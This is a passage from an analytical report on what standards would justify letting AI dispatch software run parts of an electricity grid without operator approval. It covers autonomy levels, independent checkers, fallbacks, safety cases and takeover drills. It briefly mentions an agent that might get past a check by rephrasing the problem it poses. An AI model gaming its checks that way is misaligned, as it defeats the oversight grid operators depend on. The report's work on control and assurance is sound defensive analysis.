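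Rules that require human oversight measure whether a person is present much better than they measure what that person contributes. Suppose one company keeps a certified operator who approves thousands of sound decisions a year but no longer looks closely at any of them. A second company has no operator, but an independent program tests every command against separate measurements and switches to a proven fallback when a test fails. The second company may well run the safer grid. But the first can show compliance much more easily, and the second has no recognised way to show that its checks adequately replace an operator.

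Proposed frameworks tend to add another person to the process. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want AI to enhance human decisions rather than replace them, and their design includes a regulatory officer who assesses whether the final decision meets set standards. This could work for a few major decisions a day, but an officer who had to assess a new dispatch every 15 minutes would have as many routine approvals as the operator and the same temptation to stop checking.

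## What standard would justify removing the operator?

A standard could give companies a recognised way to show that their checks replace an operator's, but none exists yet for grids. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a request for evidence from Britain's energy regulator, reports that the industry has no shared understanding of how much evidence is enough, and it proposes no new requirements. Some parts of such a standard already exist in a framework for AI agents, a certification company's recommended practice and a safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

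### Raising autonomy one level at a time

Zhang and colleagues want companies to set an agent's autonomy level as carefully as they set a protection relay. Their framework, A-CPES, has six levels, starting at A0, where the company uses no agent.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read-only | Look up information | Every item has a label showing its source, and engineers can replay the agent's work |
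| A2, advisory | Also propose solutions to approved types of problem | People can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also propose which limits to relax, without doing so | In rare conditions, its proposals reflect each limit's physical importance |
| A4, bounded loop | Also act within set limits and make a set amount of commitments | Every step stayed within the limits, and no commitments conflicted |
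| A5, supervised | Use all of these permissions under supervision | Staff took over successfully in drills across rare conditions |

The evidence has to come from rare conditions, because an agent's record on a thousand quiet evenings is little help in predicting how it would handle an ice storm. At A4 and A5, the company must also withdraw the agent periodically and measure whether the staff on duty can do the agent's work in the time available. Otherwise the staff could lose their skills while the agent continued to perform well on every measure.

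Taken literally, the rule that an agent must be retested whenever its memory or tools change would require 96 rounds of tests a day for an agent that adds to its memory after every 15-minute cycle. To avoid this, a company would have to freeze the memory between reviews and add new notes in batches, which gives up some of the learning that Zhang and colleagues value.

Six governance modules support the levels:

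- **Permission for a goal (G1).** The company specifies which problems the agent may pose, which limits it may relax, what limits apply along the way and how much it may commit.
- **An outside veto (G2).** A separate program checks the problem the agent has posed, so the agent can't pass by changing the question.
- **Review of combined tools (G3).** The company approves what the tools can do together, instead of approving each one separately.
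- **Labels on evidence (G4).** Each item shows its source and security zone, and the system treats written notes differently from measurements.
- **A register of commitments (G5).** No two agents can promise the same megawatt.
- **Records and handover (G6).** The company stores what the agent read and which version ran, and prepares people to take over.

Zhang and colleagues present no tests of these modules, and their evidence requirements contain few numbers. Ten attempts without a conflicting commitment are much weaker evidence than 10,000.

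A-CPES also never removes people completely. For dispatch that repeats through the day, Zhang and colleagues would have people approve the agent's work at checkpoints. They consider more autonomy excessive because, when no plan meets every limit, someone has to decide who has the authority to relax one. But this reason applies only in those periods. A company could let software carry out routine plans and call a person when no plan meets every limit.

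### DNV's case for continuous assurance

DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, sells verification and certification to energy companies, so it would benefit from rules that require more assurance.

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice also called RP-0671, describes a process for assembling evidence. According to DNV's *AssuranceOps*, a company first describes the system and what the people affected by it need, then turns those needs into claims. It plans how to support the claims, gathers evidence, and decides whether the evidence justifies enough confidence or the system has to change. The process covers the whole system, including the people who use it, and concentrates on the largest risks and uncertainties.

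The company repeats this work as the system changes. DNV (2023) argued when it launched the practice that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which usually lasts three to five years. That claim is too strong for a controller with frozen weights, because new readings don't change it, but they may still show that the grid has changed and the old evidence no longer applies.

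DNV returned to the argument in two papers in 2026. In the first, DNV (2026) says one-time assurance is insufficient and recommends real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. In the second, on energy networks, it says many AI projects remain at the pilot stage because of a lack of confidence in data, models and governance.

The practice also divides the work into modules, so that each company can assure its own part. Suppose the owner of the town's demand meter guarantees readings accurate to within 2 MW, and the dispatch vendor guarantees safe plans as long as the readings are that accurate. If a replacement meter is accurate only to within 5 MW, the company knows that the vendor's guarantee no longer applies and can redo only that part of the argument.

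Graham Faiz, who leads DNV's digital energy work in the UK and Ireland, said in OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital* that handing over control is justified only when the evidence shows that a system is stable and stays within defined limits, and when people can monitor and override it. But he left the exact conditions to the grid company, in discussion with its regulator. DNV and the University of York are still designing a safety-case method for autonomous AI in energy.

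### Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an assurance case as a set of claims, an argument that supports them, and the evidence behind the argument. An assurance case about safety is often called a safety case. For the town's dispatch software, the main claim might be that losing one line will never overload the other. The argument could divide this into smaller claims, for example that the line ratings are correct, that the checker rejects every unsafe plan, and that the fallback works. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence.

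UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products. It lists topics for the case to address and covers independent assessment. But UL, which publishes the standard, says it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it.

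The standard requires companies to keep testing their safety case after a product goes into use. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that companies must monitor indicators that show whether the safety case still holds, and act when one crosses its threshold. They also propose monitoring the indicators, since a broken one could make a dangerous system look safe.

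Grids would need their own version of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). Its lists of topics use road vehicles as their example, and UL did not specifically try to write extensive lists for other uses. A list for grids would have to include outdated line ratings, unsafe switching sequences and neighbouring controllers that respond to the same overload. The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* adds that UL 4600 gives no guidance on human supervision. A control room needs that guidance for as long as people may have to take over.

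Regulators should also set the acceptable level of risk for grids, because one company's mistake can cut off power to neighbouring companies' customers. Grids need a different fallback from cars, which can often stop at the side of the road, because a grid has to keep supplying power.

### Eight elements of a usable standard

None of these proposals is a complete standard for automated dispatch. A usable standard would need at least the eight elements below, most of which have some basis in published work. The rule on lowering autonomy, for example, is based partly on a response to Ofgem in which the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) calls for companies to be able to explain what evidence would make them intervene or review a decision to use AI.

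| Element | Published basis | Further requirement, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable specification | Zhang and colleagues' permission for a goal | Software can test every plan against it |
| Independent check | Zhang and colleagues' outside veto | A separate team, separate limits and, where possible, separate meters |
| Tested fallback | The Simplex design | It keeps the grid safe for longer than staff need to take over |
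| Replayable record | Zhang and colleagues' decision records | An outside body holds the records' fingerprints |
| Limits on unreviewed change | Zhang and colleagues' renewed tests; DNV's updated evidence | People review every change to the limits, checker or fallback |
| Incident reporting | Ofgem's list of possible assurance methods | Reports also go to other companies using the same product |
| Named responsible party | Faiz's view that liability lies with whoever permitted the autonomy | One named person signs the permission and can withdraw it |
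| Rule for lowering autonomy | UL 4600's indicators; Frontier Economics' advance triggers | Autonomy falls automatically at thresholds set beforehand |

The further requirements follow mainly from failures described earlier. For example, separate limits and meters would reduce the shared errors that made the checker fail in the household battery experiment. Wider incident reports matter because thousands of devices can have the same fault.

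### A dispatch system that stops asking for approval

Suppose the town's dispatch software proposes a plan every 15 minutes, and an operator approves each one. The software is an optimiser or a learned controller with frozen weights, not a language-model agent. The company wants to let it act within limits with nobody watching, while keeping an operator on call.

The specification might say:

- The permission applies only while both lines and the local generator are running and forecast demand is at most 118 MW. Actual demand may be up to 2 MW higher than forecast.
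- The software may plan imports of up to 98 MW, so that actual imports stay within the 100 MW that the N-1 rule allows.
- It may not shut down the generator or change a limit.
- If a reading is more than ten seconds old or the checker doesn't answer, the fallback takes over.
- If the forecast shows demand exceeding 118 MW within two hours, the software calls the operator.

The fallback runs the generator at 20 MW. Demand in the permitted range is at most 120 MW, so imports are at most 100 MW. If the generator fails, a second fallback activates the scheme that disconnects the factory when a line is lost. This works as long as the rest of the town uses no more than 100 MW, so the specification needs that limit as well. Both fallbacks are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

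#### Evidence that would permit the change

For a year, operators should write down why they change or reject plans, because the company can't replace checks it doesn't know about. Each kind of harmful error they catch then needs an automated check. For example, if operators often notice that a forecast doesn't match the weather outside, the checker needs a separate temperature reading.

The company can also test the checker on known errors. In the earlier illustrative example, the machine checks had to catch 98% of harmful errors to replace an operator who caught 80% of those that got through. If the checker catches all 150 of a varied set of errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 3/150, or 2%. This takes far fewer trials than measuring the failure rate of the whole system, but the test errors must resemble those that happen in practice.

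The company should also provide:

1. about a million varied simulations without a harmful decision, if it accepts one such decision in ten years, and 300 for each important rare condition
2. a year of running beside the operators, including a winter
3. tests in which engineers corrupt readings, stop the checker and disconnect the software, with the fallback working every time
4. a random sample of past decisions that engineers can replay with the same results
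5. successful takeover drills.

Even then, the software should first act under supervision for perhaps six months, because running it alongside the operators doesn't test how it handles the results of its own decisions. After that, an assessor chosen by the regulator would review the case, and a named manager at the grid company would sign the permission.

No published proposal sets thresholds like these. A regulator would have to choose them, and a large city would justify stricter ones than a small town.

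#### Evidence that would reverse it

Some events should immediately return the software to human approval, including an approved plan that breaks a limit, a replay that gives a different result, an unauthorised version change and a failed takeover drill. The fallback would run the grid until the operator arrived.

Other warnings are statistical. If the checker rejected one plan in 1,000 during testing and the software makes 672 plans a week, the company should expect about 0.7 rejections a week. If rejections are independent, five or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in 30 years. Five rejections therefore suggest that something has changed, even if the checker caught every bad plan. Real rejections often come in groups, so this threshold would cause some false alarms, but each would only require a person to approve plans for a while.

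The company also has to know that the count works. Every day, it could send the checker a plainly unsafe plan that cannot reach the equipment and confirm that the checker rejects it.

A warning should lower the autonomy level automatically, and people should have to find its cause and repeat the affected tests before raising the level again. Otherwise, a company under pressure to save money could explain away each warning and leave the software in charge.

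### Would the cost delay useful automation?

Grid companies have good reasons to automate. The number of balancing instructions from Britain's national control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Faiz estimates that tens to hundreds of millions of pounds may be tied up in technically sound projects that never reach normal use, but cites only general industry experience as evidence.

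Uncertainty about testing and validation can also slow AI adoption, according to *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), which drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews for the British government. A clear standard might therefore speed up some projects, although nobody has shown this for grids.

The standard should vary between systems. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear industry, considers both a system's level of autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Forecasting tools that take no action would need much less evidence. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that one such tool, from the startup Open Climate Fix, halved errors in solar forecasts for Britain's grid and saves £30 million a year. A battery whose hardware prevents it from overloading a line would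 also need less evidence.

The delay would be at least 18 months for the town. That is reasonable for software that could black out the town, but small companies may struggle to pay for the tests. Yu has since recommended a national testing centre, which could let these companies share the cost.

### Can a fixed standard suit a system that changes?

If a standard approves one exact version, companies may put off useful updates. The standard should instead keep the requirements, the checker and the fallback the same while letting the controller change. After each retraining, a computer can rerun the simulations automatically. A million trials at one per second take about 12 days on one computer, so a company that retrains weekly would need at least two.

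The company can't repeat a year of running the system beside the operators for every new version. Evidence from that year therefore supports the unchanged parts much better than it supports the latest controller, so the safety case should rely mainly on the checker and fallback. This is harder for a language-model agent with many possible tools and actions, because the company may not be able to write a complete checker for it.

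If a company updates the evidence automatically, it could produce a new safety case every week that nobody reads. People need to review any change to the limits, the checker or the fallback, and to look at the whole case at set intervals even if every automatic test has passed.

### Could a certificate create false confidence?

A safety case could give false assurance, since even a long, well-written one may contain a false assumption. The risk is greater if the company being assessed chooses both the definition of safety and the assessor. UL 4600 lets the company choose the definition, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

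*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter method, in which each conclusion should follow logically from the claims below it, and the people writing the case should look for doubts and judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. For the town, writing down the assumption that the line ratings are correct shows that someone has to inspect the lines.

This method makes false confidence less likely, but people can still overlook a doubt, so regulators should set the acceptable risk, choose the assessor and publish failures. A certificate should state the conditions it covers. An assessor who examines one controller at a time can miss the kind of interaction that RAND found in simulations with many AI users. The company should therefore repeat the relevant tests when neighbouring companies install similar software.

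### Can staff take over if they rarely act?

Takeover drills are the best available test of whether staff can still take over, but a few successes prove little. If staff pass 12 drills in a year without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 25% on their chance of failing the next one. Sixty straight passes would lower that bound to 5%. A company with five operators could run 60 drills in a year by drilling each operator monthly. The bound applies to the group as a whole, so one operator could still be much weaker than the others.

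Drills also have to resemble real failures. Staff who know the date can prepare, so some drills should come without warning. The company can practise ordinary takeovers on the real grid, but it will need a simulator for ice storms and broken generators.

Automatic protection still has to handle collapses as fast as Spain's, and the fallback has to keep the grid safe until someone is ready to take over. If drills show that staff need 40 minutes and the fallback is safe for only 15, the company should keep an operator on duty.
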